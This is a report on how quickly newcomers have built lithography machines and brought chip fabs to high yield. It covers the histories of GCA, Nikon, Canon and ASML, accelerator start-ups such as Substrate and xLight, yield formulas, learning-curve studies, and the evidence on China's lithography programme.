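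The fast case also had a modest goal. ASML's first immersion machines served the 90 nm node, and the XT:1700i was aimed at 45 nm. Semiconductor Digest reported overlay under 10 nm on the XT:1250i, whereas a current immersion machine achieves 1.3 nm, and multipatterning at 7 nm depends on that precision. To reach it, ASML built a new platform, the NXT, with magnetically levitated stages and a new system for measuring their position. The AI Futures Project dates the model capable of 7 nm, the NXT:1980Di, to 2015 and TSMC's 7 nm production to 2018. Those dates are 12 and 15 years after the immersion prototype, about as long as EUV took. Some of that time reflects the order in which chipmakers move through nodes, since they did not need a 7 nm machine in 2007, and a newcomer that aims straight at 7 nm could skip part of it.

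### Nikon, Canon and ASML as newcomers

Newcomers have displaced lithography leaders before. In the early 1970s, toolmakers wanted to replace machines that held the mask against the wafer or just above it. According to the Chip History Center's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, IBM and Philips tried and failed to turn the photo-repeater, a device for making masks, into a machine that printed directly on wafers, and Perkin-Elmer's scanning projection machine took over from 1973.

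The American firm GCA made the first commercial stepper, the DSW 4800, which descended from its own photo-repeater. A stepper prints one small field of the wafer through a reducing lens, moves the wafer and prints the next. GCA announced the machine in 1978, by the museum's account. Early steppers cost twice as much as the alternatives and ran considerably slower, according to the industry association SEMI's tribute to Bill Tobey, who championed the machine at GCA. The DSW 4800 could print one-micron features, but chipmakers bought it for its overlay, according to the Chip History Center's *GCA*. By 1981 GCA had over 90% of the lithography for the leading memory chips of the day, according to FAB's *Shipping Junk*, an unsigned online history whose figures are best read as approximate.

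Nikon, a Japanese optics company, took about two years to go from prototype to product. It delivered a stepper to a Japanese research consortium in 1978 and put the NSR-1010G on sale in 1980, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *g-line stepper*. Its first customers were the Japanese chipmakers NEC and Toshiba. Canon followed with a commercial stepper in 1984. Both companies made larger lenses than GCA's, which increased the area of one exposure from 10 mm square to 15 mm square, according to the museum's *Japan Semiconductor Innovation 50*. The machines therefore needed fewer than half as many steps to fill a wafer. Around 1995, Nikon and Canon together held 70% to 80% of the market, according to the museum's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography*.

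GCA's troubles made this easier. According to FAB, GCA mislaid about $1 million worth of lenses in 1984 while service complaints piled up. It lost roughly $100 million in the industry slump of 1985 and 1986 and cut its payroll by about 70%. Jim Gallagher, who ran GCA's equipment business, said on a podcast covered by SemiWiki that the firm tried to sell operations once everybody knew it was in trouble, and got the lowest prices for them. The conglomerate General Signal bought GCA in 1988 and closed the stepper business in 1993.

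Three of Nikon's advantages are relevant to a newcomer today. It had mastered lenses, the hardest component, before it entered lithography. The light source was a mercury lamp that anyone could buy. Its customers were Japanese memory makers, who were taking over the world market and could test machines close to home. China's toolmakers also have large domestic customers, but they start behind on optics, and ASML has shown no sign of GCA's disarray.

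ASML's start was slower. Philips and the equipment maker ASMI founded it in 1984, and it launched its first stepper that year, using research Philips had begun in the early 1970s. In 1986 it launched a second model, whose alignment system became the basis for later machines, and began its partnership with ZEISS. By 1988 it still had few customers and could not support itself. ASMI pulled out and Philips announced a major cost-cutting programme. By ASML's account, it survived because Henk Bodt, a Philips board member, persuaded his colleagues to fund it once more. The PAS 5500, launched in the early 1990s, won the customers that made ASML profitable, and the company listed its shares in 1995.

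ASML took about seven years from its founding to produce a profitable machine, or nearly 20 counting Philips's research. It became the largest lithography company only in 2001, when it bought SVG Lithography, the last American supplier. ASML would have failed, like other entrants of the 1980s, if the Philips board had voted the other way.

### Methods that never reached volume, and firms that gave up

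X-ray lithography was the favourite to succeed DUV for much of the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers at MIT made the first working devices with it in 1972, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to kill 2 monopolies with 1 tool*, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. Ordinary lenses cannot focus X-rays, so the machine held the mask just above the wafer and printed the pattern at full size, along with any errors in the mask. DUV machines shrink the image fourfold or more, which also shrinks any mask errors. IBM and the Japanese telephone company NTT gave up when they judged the mask problems impossible to solve, VerWey writes.

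Canon had invested heavily in the same method. In late 2000 it announced that it would stop in 2001, and argued that the work would give it a head start in EUV. By 2009 it had left EUV too.

Electron projection, which uses a broad beam of electrons instead of light, failed because it was too slow. Semiconductor Digest reported that a version that Lucent, ASML and Applied Materials favoured in 1999 was due in 2004 or 2005 and was expected to process only 15 wafers per hour. ASML dissolved its joint venture with Applied Materials in early 2001, citing the low throughput and the better prospects of EUV. Nikon continued with its own version until 2005. In 1997 an American industry consortium had ranked X-ray, electron projection and ion projection above EUV, but none of the three reached volume production.

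Nikon and Canon also failed with EUV, even though it was the right technology. Like ASML, both promised customers early EUV machines by the mid-2000s and production models by 2009. The Japanese government supported them by backing a development consortium from 2002, and Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV. In 2007 Nikon said that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and to Selete, a Japanese joint venture. Nikon stopped developing EUV in 2011, when the cost exceeded what it was willing to spend.

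Part of their difficulty was political. The US government saw Japanese toolmakers as a threat to American industry and would not let the American consortium behind EUV license its results to them, while ASML negotiated access. The consortium's former head later wrote that this exclusion prevented a robust competitive market in EUV from forming. The two cases differ in that Japanese firms could still buy parts and publish with foreign researchers. Even so, two of the strongest optical companies in the world, shut out of the leading programme, could not finish an EUV machine on their own.

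Canon never became a significant supplier of immersion DUV machines. This may be partly because it spent years on X-ray lithography, ending that work just as immersion began, and partly because of the cost of matching ASML's two-stage platform. The AI Futures Project counts only ASML and Nikon as examples to learn from, and Nikon's share of the immersion market today is at most about 1%.

Canon has since pursued nanoimprint lithography, which presses a patterned template into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and peels the template away. The process needs neither a powerful light source nor a large lens. But the template touches the wafer, so particles and wear cause defects, and its pattern has to be the same size as the printed one, as with X-ray masks. Canon bought the American nanoimprint firm Molecular Imprints in 2014, put a chipmaking machine on sale in October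 2023, and shipped one to a research institute in Texas in 2024.

Prinano, a Chinese start-up, says its nanoimprint process can make photonic chips, which handle light instead of electric current, on 8-inch wafers and cut costs by 90% (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). The method's suitability for advanced chips was still in dispute in June 2026, when *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) described a debate over its volumes, yields and value beyond photonic chips. If Prinano's claims hold up, nanoimprint will have found a use outside the processors that AI systems need, as often happens with lithography methods that cannot match the throughput or defect levels of the main one.

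### Substrate and xLight

Two American start-ups now want to use particle accelerators to make the light for chip printing, and they are attempting different things. Substrate intends to build a complete machine and run its own fabs. xLight wants to replace only the light source and to sell light to fabs that use ASML's machines. (Substrate the company is separate from The Substrate, the publication that worked with the AI Futures Project on its forecast.)

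Substrate came out of secrecy on 28 October 2025 with $100 million in funding. Its machine generates X-rays with a built-in accelerator. According to IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC*, the company first printed fine patterns repeatedly in early 2024, after stopping vibrations by adjusting the air conditioning. It has since held demonstrations at US national laboratories. The public evidence consists mainly of two micrographs, one showing contacts 13 nm apart. Substrate has not disclosed the wavelength it uses, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the problems that defeated IBM it has avoided.

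Substrate's founder, James Proud, says that an advanced wafer now costs about $100,000 to make and that his approach could cut this to a tenth before 2030, according to TrendForce (2025). He also said the company would need three years to produce its first processors, which would mean late 2028. That is unlikely even if the machine works, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), because Substrate would also have to develop a manufacturing process to rival TSMC's and build fabs that cost about $15 billion each. Hutcheson (2025) noted in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* that the company had received extraordinary press coverage despite having no product for sale.

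Substrate has reached the milestone of a first printed pattern. ASML was at the same point with EUV in 2006, when it had ZEISS as a partner, a consortium's research and 22 years of experience selling lithography machines. Substrate's $100 million is less than half of what Intel's consortium committed to American laboratories in 1997 alone. Micrographs also don't show wafers per hour, overlay between layers, or how long a machine can run before it breaks down, which are the problems that stopped most of the methods above.

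xLight, based in California, is building a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets with alternating poles, which shake them from side to side so that they emit light. One such laser could serve up to 16 lithography machines from a building outside the fab, according to xLight (2026). A slide presentation by its chief executive, Kelez, *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, sets targets for source power as high as 3,000 W, against the 250 W that ASML's customers had in 2018. The light can also be tuned to shorter wavelengths, which would allow finer patterns if anyone built optics and resists for them.

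The US government signed a $150 million award to xLight in June 2026, when the company was in talks to raise another $350 million (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*). The money is for a prototype that has not been built yet. xLight plans to use the prototype from 2028 at a research complex in Albany, New York, and test it there on existing EUV machines, according to NIST, which manages the award. Kelez's roadmap schedules production systems by 2030.

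ASML responded that its own source remains better on cost and performance, and Bits&Chips' *xLight gets federal boost for EUV source* reports that ASML plans to reach 1,000 W. Beyond that power, other factors, such as stage speed and resist sensitivity, will limit throughput. If a shared source stops, every machine connected to it also stops, unless the fab has a spare.

xLight's source supplies light to ASML's machines, so even if xLight succeeded completely, a newcomer would still lack the lenses, stages and software of a lithography machine. But that success would show that a country could avoid the tin source that delayed EUV for years. Li (2026), in *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*, reports a third accelerator-based entrant.

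### All the cases, and what an average of the successes leaves out

The table gathers the cases above. Dashes mark dates that are not firmly established.

| Firm and technology | Prototype | First sale or shipment | Volume use, or end | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCA, steppers | – | 1977–78 | Volume about 1981; closed 1993 | Better overlay, then poor quality control and heavy losses |
| Nikon, steppers | 1978 | 1980 | Volume in the early 1980s | Strong lenses and nearby customers |
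| Canon, steppers | – | 1984 | Volume in the later 1980s | Larger exposure area |
| ASML, steppers | 1984 | 1984 | Profit in the early 1990s | Philips's rescue, then the PAS 5500 |
| ASML, immersion DUV | 2003 | 2004 | Volume 2006–07 | Existing platform, laser, masks and resist |
| ASML, EUV | 2006 | 2010 | Volume 2019–20 | New source, optics, masks and resist |
| Several firms, 157 nm DUV | Early 2000s | None | Gave way to immersion from 2003 | Lens material |
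| IBM and NTT, X-ray | 1972 (at MIT) | – | Both gave up | Masks |
| Canon, X-ray | – | – | Ended 2001 | Switched to EUV |
| ASML and Applied Materials, electron projection | – | None | Ended 2001 | Throughput |
| Nikon, electron projection | – | – | Ended 2005 | Throughput |
| Canon, EUV | – | None | Ended by 2009 | Technical difficulty |
| Nikon, EUV | About 2007 | None | Ended 2011 | Cost |
| Canon, immersion DUV | – | – | Never a significant supplier | Possibly resources spent elsewhere |
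| Canon, nanoimprint | – | 2023 | Undecided | Doubts about yield and volume |
| Substrate, X-ray | 2024 (repeatable patterns) | None | First chips promised for about 2028 | – |
| xLight, accelerator source | Planned for 2028 | None | Production systems planned by 2030 | – |

Five of the successes have usable dates: about four years for GCA (1977 to 1981), at least two for Nikon, seven for ASML's steppers, three for immersion and 13 for EUV. Their average, just under six years, is too short as an estimate for a newcomer because it leaves out every project that ran for years and produced nothing (survivorship bias). Only six of the 14 cases with a known ending reached volume production.

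A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, takes S years when it succeeds and wastes F years when it fails, and that a country starts again after each failure. The average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p, so the expected wait is

T = S + F × (1 − p)/p

If a failed attempt lasts as long as a successful one, the expected wait is S/p. With S at 5.8 years and p at 6/14, that is about 13.5 years, more than twice the average among the successes.

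The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that each new attempt starts from nothing. A second attempt inherits staff, suppliers and lessons from the first, and a government can run several attempts at once. For EUV alone, with one success among three firms and 13 years to volume, the formula gives an implausible 39 years.

The count of failures is uncertain and could mislead in either direction. Histories of lithography cover IBM and Canon but omit smaller firms that tried and vanished, so the true success rate for newcomers is probably lower than six in 14. But five of the eight failures came from a method that proved unworkable or uncompetitive, and a newcomer that copies EUV or immersion DUV already knows that the method works. The closest precedents for such a newcomer are Nikon and Canon, which had the right method in EUV and still stopped.

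Nikon stopped because of the cost, which a state could cover. Canon had struggled with the technology, and more money might not have solved that. In China, state backing alone has not been enough so far. The AI Futures Project reports that SMEE, which China set up in 2002 to build DUV machines, has sold hardly any of its 90 nm model.

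## How fast fabs reach high yield

After a newcomer delivers a good machine, the fab still has to fit it into a process of many hundreds of steps, and most early chips fail. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that up to 90% of a memory chip's early output can be defective, and that experience can bring the failure rate below 10%. That improvement usually takes years, and it takes longest for large chips.

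### The yield formula

A defect is any flaw that stops a circuit working, such as a particle that bridges two wires or a pinhole in an insulating film. Chipmakers track defect density, the average number of defects per square centimetre of wafer. Leachman (2014) derives yield from defect density in the Berkeley course notes *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, assuming that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a chip.

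A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so at 0.5 defects per square centimetre it carries about 353 defects. Each defect has a 706 in 707 chance of missing a particular chip of 1 cm². The chance that all 353 miss it is 706/707 multiplied by itself 353 times, or about 61%. For any chip much smaller than the wafer, the result is almost exactly

yield = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the defect density. A typical phone processor has an area of about 1 cm², and a large AI processor about 8 cm². At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of the phone chips work but only 2% of the AI chips. At 0.1, the figures are 90% and 45%.

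Real defects tend to cluster, so several may land on one chip and leave neighbouring chips with none. The simple formula therefore understates yield for large chips, and Leachman recommends it only for chips up to about 0.25 cm² or when the average chip has less than one defect. Other formulas allow defect density to vary across the wafer, moderately in Murphy's and widely in Seeds's.

| Chip area and defect density | Simple formula | Murphy | Seeds |
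|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² at 0.5 | 61% | 62% | 67% |
| 1 cm² at 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 8 cm² at 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| 8 cm² at 0.1 | 45% | 47% | 56% |

The choice of formula hardly affects the estimated yield of the phone chip, but it changes the estimate for the AI chip in a poor process tenfold. Any estimate of early AI chip yields that doesn't state its formula is therefore very uncertain.

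Defect densities from different steps add up, so their effects on yield multiply. Suppose a newcomer's lithography machine adds 0.01 defects per square centimetre at each exposure, on top of what a mature machine would add. A 7 nm chip made with DUV needs 34 exposures, which would add 0.34 defects per square centimetre. The fab would lose 29% of the phone chips it would otherwise have made, and 93% of the AI chips. An EUV process with nine exposures would lose 9% and 51%. An immature machine therefore reduces yield more in a process that relies on multipatterning.

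Leachman calls some yield losses systematic rather than random, such as those from films that are too thin at the wafer's edge, patterns missing because the surface was not level under the lens, or a run of wafers that went through a faulty tool. He and a colleague, Neil Berglund, surveyed fabs belonging to five chipmakers in 2002 and 2003, and systematic losses were larger than random ones for eight of the 11 products in their results. Engineers can usually reduce systematic losses faster because these leave a recognisable pattern on the wafer, whereas reducing random defects requires cleaner equipment and a cleaner process.

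### Why AI chips need a mature process

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 88 AI chips of 8 cm², ignoring waste at the edge. By the simple formula, fewer than two work at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, and about 40 work at 0.1. The wafer costs the same in both cases, so each working chip costs roughly 25 times as much at the higher defect density. A working phone chip costs only about 1.5 times as much. A fab can therefore sell phone chips profitably from a process that would be far too expensive for AI chips without some way of tolerating defects.

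Designers build spare circuits into chips so that some defects can be tolerated. An AI processor consists largely of identical computing blocks, so the manufacturer can switch off faulty ones and still sell the chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor of about 8 cm² launched in 2022, contains 144 such blocks, and its main version uses 132.

Spare circuits can greatly increase yield. Suppose that 64 identical blocks fill 80% of an 8 cm² chip, that the chip can be sold with up to eight of them switched off, and that any defect in the remaining 1.6 cm² makes it unsaleable. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, an average chip has about three bad blocks, so almost every chip has eight or fewer. Yield then depends on the area without spares, and the spares raise it from 2% to about 45%. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, they raise it from 45% to about 85%.

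Splitting the processor into smaller pieces also reduces the silicon wasted on defects. At 0.5 defects per cm², about 14% of 4 cm² pieces work. If the fab tests the pieces before joining them in pairs, it uses about a seventh as much silicon per working processor as it would with a single 8 cm² chip.

Neither method helps much against systematic losses. A block damaged by a stray particle is easy to switch off, but a misalignment between two layers can damage every block in the exposure field. Leachman lists several losses that follow the pattern of exposures across the wafer or grow towards its edge. An immature lithography machine is likely to produce such faults, so the 45% in the example is probably the most a newcomer could achieve at that defect density.

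### How quickly losses fall

Chipmakers guard their yield figures, and surveys covering several companies are rare. Leachman and Berglund's survey is old, but it follows three nodes from the first wafers onwards. They adjusted the results to a 0.5 cm² chip and measured the number of months from the first wafer started by any participant to the first time any participant reached a given level of yield loss.

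| Node | First wafer | Months to 50% loss | To 40% | To 30% | To 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | November 1995 | 16 | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| 250 nm | April 1997 | 22 | 24 | 45 | 61 |
| 180 nm | May 1999 | 24 | 31 | 36 | 36 |

The group took 16 to 24 months to reach a chip yield of at least 50% and three to five years to reach at least 80%. On average, losses fell by 4.4% a month at 350 nm, 4.0% at 250 nm and 6.5% at 180 nm. Rates for individual product lines varied far more, from 2% to 12% a month at 180 nm alone. At the average rates, cutting defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 would take two years at 180 nm and more than three at 250 nm.

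Combining this survey with an earlier one by Berkeley, Leachman finds that both starting and mature yields fell with each generation from 500 nm to 180 nm, even though learning became faster. Companies also differed widely at the same node. At 180 nm, one company's product had a defect density of 1.44, while another's had 0.12.

Engineers cannot fix everything at once, partly because large problems hide smaller ones. Leachman reports that transistor faults dominate when a process is new, and that faults in the wiring above the transistors become visible only later, though they were present from the start. Staff at one fab told surveyors, "We work on the problems that we can see." A change to an early manufacturing step may also take months to show its full effect on working chips.

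Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, used defect densities from the Berkeley survey to show that fabs that introduced a process with many defects struggled to catch up with fabs that began with few, especially at the most advanced nodes. They also simulated the cost for eight processes that made 4-megabit memory chips. A chip would have cost $15 with no losses, but one early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per chip than the best producer. Some differences persisted after three years.

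Entering the market late cost memory chipmakers more than starting with poor yields, because memory prices fell quickly. This gives commercial chipmakers a reason to start volume production before a process is mature. A government that wants chips its firms cannot import also has a reason to start early.

### Ramps at the leading edge

Recent ramps at the largest chipmakers have often been faster than those in the Berkeley data, going by the companies' own dates. In the table, "risk production" means trial production that a chipmaker runs at its own or its customers' risk before fully qualifying the process.

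| Fab and process | Trial production or first chips | Volume production | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 7 nm | Risk production, April 2017 | April 2018 | Company statements |
| TSMC, 5 nm | Risk production, early 2019 | 2020 | Company statements |
| TSMC, 3 nm | Risk production, 2021 | December 2022 | Company statements |
| Samsung, 3 nm | Test chip design, 2021 | Announced June 2022 | Company statements |
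| Intel, 10 nm | Limited shipments, 2018 | 2019, against a plan of 2016 | Company statements |
| Intel, 18A | Risk production, April 2025 | Late 2025 | Company statements |
| TSMC Arizona, 4 nm | Engineering wafers, April 2024 | Late 2024 | Company statements |
| SMIC, 7 nm | In bitcoin-mining machines, 2021 | In Huawei phones, 2023 | Analysis of purchased products |
| Rapidus, 2 nm | Working transistors, July 2025 | Target of 2027 | Company statements |

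TSMC took about a year to go from trial to volume production at 7 nm, and somewhat longer at 5 nm and 3 nm. In December 2019 it told a conference that a 5 nm test chip of about 0.18 cm² yielded 80% on average. By the simple formula, that implies roughly 1.2 defects per square centimetre, at which a 1 cm² phone chip would yield only 29%. In August 2020 TSMC put the defect density at roughly 0.1 per square centimetre. The two figures may not be on the same basis, and the conference result was probably some months old, but the improvement was much faster than the Berkeley averages. By then TSMC had been making 7 nm chips for two years and had used EUV on a later version of that process.

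A company can announce volume production while its yield is still low. Samsung announced 3 nm production in June 2022, six months before TSMC, using a new type of transistor. Its first customer was reportedly a designer of bitcoin-mining chips, which are small and repetitive and so suit a process with many defects. Estimates of the yield by Korean brokers and newspapers over the next two years ranged from about 20% to 60%. Samsung does not publish its yields, and the estimates rarely included the size of the chip, so it is unclear how well the process worked.

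Intel's 10 nm process is the most relevant warning for a country without EUV. The process was about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm and relied on DUV with multipatterning. Intel was then among the most experienced chipmakers and had the best machines on the market, but it still reached volume production three years late. Its chief executive blamed the delay partly on the number of exposures some layers needed.

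Intel's recovery with 18A has also been gradual. In September 2024 it reported a defect density below 0.4 defects per cm², which would give a yield of at least 67% on a 1 cm² chip. It began volume production in late 2025. That October, its finance chief said yields were high enough to supply customers but too low for the profit margin the company wanted. He expected yields to be high enough for that margin around the end of 2026, about a year after volume production began, and to reach an industry standard the following year.

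TSMC's Arizona fab shows how quickly a new site can reach good yields when the process already works elsewhere. The company announced the plant in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024, but in 2023 it moved the date to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers. In September 2024, the economist Pinelopi Goldberg (2024) noted that the plant was reportedly on track for its 2025 targets, although many observers had expected it to fail. In October, a TSMC executive said that yields in trial production were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Volume production began in late 2024. TSMC had been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan since 2022, and it sent experienced engineers to Arizona and used the same kinds of machines there.

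In 2022 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a chip from SMIC's DUV-based 7 nm process in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale since 2021. In 2023 it found a chip made with a more capable version of the process in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018, so SMIC followed three years later for mining chips and five years later for phones.

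The order fits the yield formula. The mining chip was about 0.2 cm². At 1.5 defects per square centimetre, 74% of these chips would work, compared with 22% of 1 cm² phone chips and almost no 8 cm² AI chips.

The best-known yield figure for SMIC's AI chips comes from unnamed sources, who told the Financial Times in February 2025 that nearly 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. The main pieces of silicon in these chips have an area of roughly 6.5 cm². If a chip counts as good only when every circuit works, a 40% yield implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, close to TSMC's figure for a healthy 5 nm process. If Huawei can sell chips with some blocks switched off, and only a fifth of the area has no spares, the same yield is compatible with 0.7 per square centimetre. The higher density seems more likely for a process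 with so many exposures. The leaked figure is therefore some evidence of how many chips Huawei could sell, but very little evidence of how mature SMIC's process was.

**Rapidus at 2 nm.** Large Japanese companies founded the chipmaker Rapidus in 2022 with heavy state support. IBM agreed that year to help it develop a 2 nm process, and ASML supplied an EUV machine, which Rapidus installed at its fab in Hokkaido in December 2024. In July 2025 Rapidus announced that transistors on its first wafers worked. A single transistor is so small that it will work at almost any defect density, so this result does not indicate the yield of complete chips.

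Rapidus gave itself about two years to go from its prototype to volume production in 2027, while TSMC typically needs a year to a year and a half from risk production. The plan is ambitious for a company with no earlier node to learn from. Rapidus can buy the best machines and has a partner that has already demonstrated the process, and a Chinese fab using domestic EUV machines would have neither. Missing the 2027 date would make the case for a fast Chinese ramp look weaker, but meeting it would mainly show what a newcomer can do with foreign help.

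### Learning from one's own output and from others

Learning by doing is the fall in costs that comes with production experience. Economists usually express it as a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a chip falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a rate of 20%, a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, which is about ten doublings, cuts the cost by almost 90%. In chipmaking, most of that saving comes from higher yield.

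Irwin and Klenow produced the standard estimate. They used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on prices and on the shipments of 32 firms, covering seven generations of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. They had no data on costs. Instead, they inferred each firm's costs from the market price, its market share and an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. Their measure of experience for each firm was

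experience = own output + a × output of other firms in the same country + b × output of firms abroad

with both outputs cumulative. If a and b are zero, a firm learns only from its own production. If both are one, it learns as much from a rival's chip as from its own.

The learning rate averaged 20%, and a firm learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip made by another firm. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so a firm learned more in total from others' output than from its own. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

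*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2024) applies a similar method to contract chipmakers. It uses 17,089 responses to a quarterly industry survey from 2004 to 2019, in which companies that design chips reported what they paid for wafers, how many they bought and from which country. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which sources of learning the model includes. It is 4.5% if chipmakers learn only from making the same type of chip themselves, 12.4% if they also learn from making other types, and 22.3% if they also learn from producers abroad. In the full model, a chipmaker learns about as much from making one wafer itself as from seven wafers made in other countries.

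By that ratio, if the rest of the world has made one million wafers at a node, a follower begins with experience equal to about 140,000 wafers of its own. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month would need seven months to accumulate as much. This rough estimate assumes that the average spillover applies to the newcomer, which is doubtful if the newcomer is Chinese.

Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the knowledge spreads through customers, suppliers such as ASML, licences, and engineers who change jobs. For example, if TSMC and ASML improve a step together, ASML may bring the improvement to other fabs. In their history of the industry, no country outside the United States built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They stress that firms can also withhold knowledge. Export controls block several of these routes for Chinese fabs at the most advanced nodes, so China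 probably receives smaller spillovers than average.

The evidence for spillovers is also indirect. Followers such as China entered each node at lower prices than the leaders, and their prices then fell more slowly. The paper interprets this as a sign that they had already learned from others, but lower quality or temporary subsidies could produce the same pattern. The model allows for wages, some measures of chip complexity and subsidies that stay constant over time. The paper concedes that it cannot rule out subsidies aimed at early production, but notes that followers other than China show the same pattern.

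The survey's few direct reports of yield, from 2005 to 2008, are hard to compare across countries. All orders from China had yields above 75%, the top band, compared with 89% of orders from Taiwan and 78% from the United States. This is probably because Chinese fabs were making older chips.

Researchers disagree about how much a firm's experience with one generation helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a worthwhile effect in only two of seven memory generations, which could help explain how seven new firms entered at the 64K generation. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found that such effects were pervasive in another type of memory chip and, like Irwin and Klenow, that firms learn mainly from their own output. Cabral and Leiblein's *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing* (2001) found that experience with the generation just before made a chipmaker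 more likely to adopt a new process, while experience with older ones did not. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that output of a different type of chip counts about a fifth as much toward learning as output of the same type.

Skipping a node seems risky for a country following the leaders. SMIC's work at 7 nm should help it at 5 nm, but its older, larger fabs would help much less.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), by Nile Hatch and David Mowery, draws on the Berkeley survey's records of defect densities in new processes. It argues that the learning curve results from deliberate efforts to raise yield and is not a by-product of volume. An earlier version of the analysis, which Appleyard and colleagues describe, found that fabs could speed up learning by assigning more engineers to experiments and problem-solving, but that this slowed improvement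 in the other processes running in the same building.

Hatch and Mowery also found that some knowledge is lost when a process moves from the development site to the factory, because part of it applies only where engineers acquired it. Fabs did better when they had a dedicated development line, when it was close to the factory and when both used the same equipment. Some chipmakers go further and reproduce every detail of a working process at the new site, a strategy Intel calls "Copy Exactly". *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) analyses this as a trade-off, since changing the recipe may improve the process in the long run but conflicts with learning to run the existing one.

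*Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (2001), by Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn, uses a theoretical model, with no estimates from data, to examine the choice between using machine time for experiments and using it to make chips for sale. Experiments cost the most in lost sales early in the ramp, when prices are high, but early learning is also worth more because it benefits everything the fab makes afterwards. In the model, faster production also causes more defects. The trade-off is hardest for a fab with few machines, because each wafer it uses for an experiment is a larger share of its output.

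### When the machines are immature too

The fabs in these studies bought their equipment from established suppliers, so the studies don't measure what happens when the lithography machines are new as well. The statistical models also cannot separate the effect of the machines from the fabs' own learning. Goldberg and colleagues say that their estimate of learning across borders includes improvements in lithography machines, and Irwin and Klenow group technical change from outside the firm into a single term. Applying a learning rate of 20% or 22% therefore means assuming that a supplier like ASML is also improving its machines.

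Immature machines would slow learning. A fab whose machine has half the speed and half the availability of a mature one needs four times as long to gain the same experience. Experiments also take longer because they need the same machine. Each upgrade to the machine changes the process, so engineers have to repeat some of their earlier work. Appleyard and colleagues describe new process steps on new equipment as the hardest to develop, because engineers must learn about both at the same time.

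Differences between lithography machines also reduce yield. At some point during the three generations in Leachman's survey, all but one of the chipmakers began to send each wafer through the same machine for all its critical layers. This made their fabs less flexible, but yields rose enough to make up for it. Small differences reduced yield even among machines that came from established suppliers and met their specifications, and a newcomer's machines would probably vary more.

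A fab that already runs well can avoid part of this difficulty by using the new machine for one layer, keeping the old machines for the rest, and comparing yields. Suppose a 1 cm² chip yields 80% on the old machines and 78% when the new one prints a single layer. By the yield formula, the new machine has added 0.025 defects per square centimetre. If it added that many on each of the 34 exposures of a 7 nm chip, yield would fall from 80% to about 34%. A successful trial on one layer is therefore weak evidence that the machine could take over the whole process.

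SMIC reportedly has Chinese immersion machines on trial, and it can compare them with the ASML machines on which it already runs a 7 nm process. No Chinese fab has a working EUV line to compare with, so engineers would have to find the faults in a domestic EUV machine, its masks and its resist at the same time, as ASML's first EUV customers did.

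## What reports show of China's lithography programme

As of early December 2026, Chinese chipmakers are testing a small number of domestic immersion DUV machines, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has an EUV prototype that produces light but has printed no chips. Chinese companies also sell older types of lithography machine. No chipmaker has published the throughput, overlay or yield of a Chinese immersion machine, and nobody has shown the EUV prototype in public. Most public information about the immersion machines and the EUV prototype comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

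### How reliable the evidence is

Each kind of evidence about the programme can support only certain conclusions.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can establish | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named insiders who admit a weakness | A Huawei executive's remark that China still relies on DUV | That China has not reached a milestone | Strong |
| State tenders and company records | The government's purchase of an SMEE machine in December 2025 | That a product or a company exists | Strong but narrow |
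| Laboratory papers | Conversion efficiency of a light source in Shanghai | That one component works in a laboratory | Strong for the component, weak for a machine |
| Unnamed sources in the press | SMIC's trial of an immersion machine | That a project exists, and roughly how far along it is | Fair if several newsrooms agree, otherwise weak |
| Company claims and trade fairs | SMEE's figures for wafers and availability | What the company wants buyers to believe | Weak |
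| Patents | SMEE's 2023 application for an EUV light source | That engineers are working on an idea | Weak |

Repetition can make this evidence look stronger than it is. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported, from two anonymous sources, that SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine. Ma (2025), in *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit*, repeated the report in the state-run China Daily, relying on the same two sources. Most later news about the machine comes from the Financial Times, The Information and Reuters, and some sources may have spoken to more than one of these outlets.

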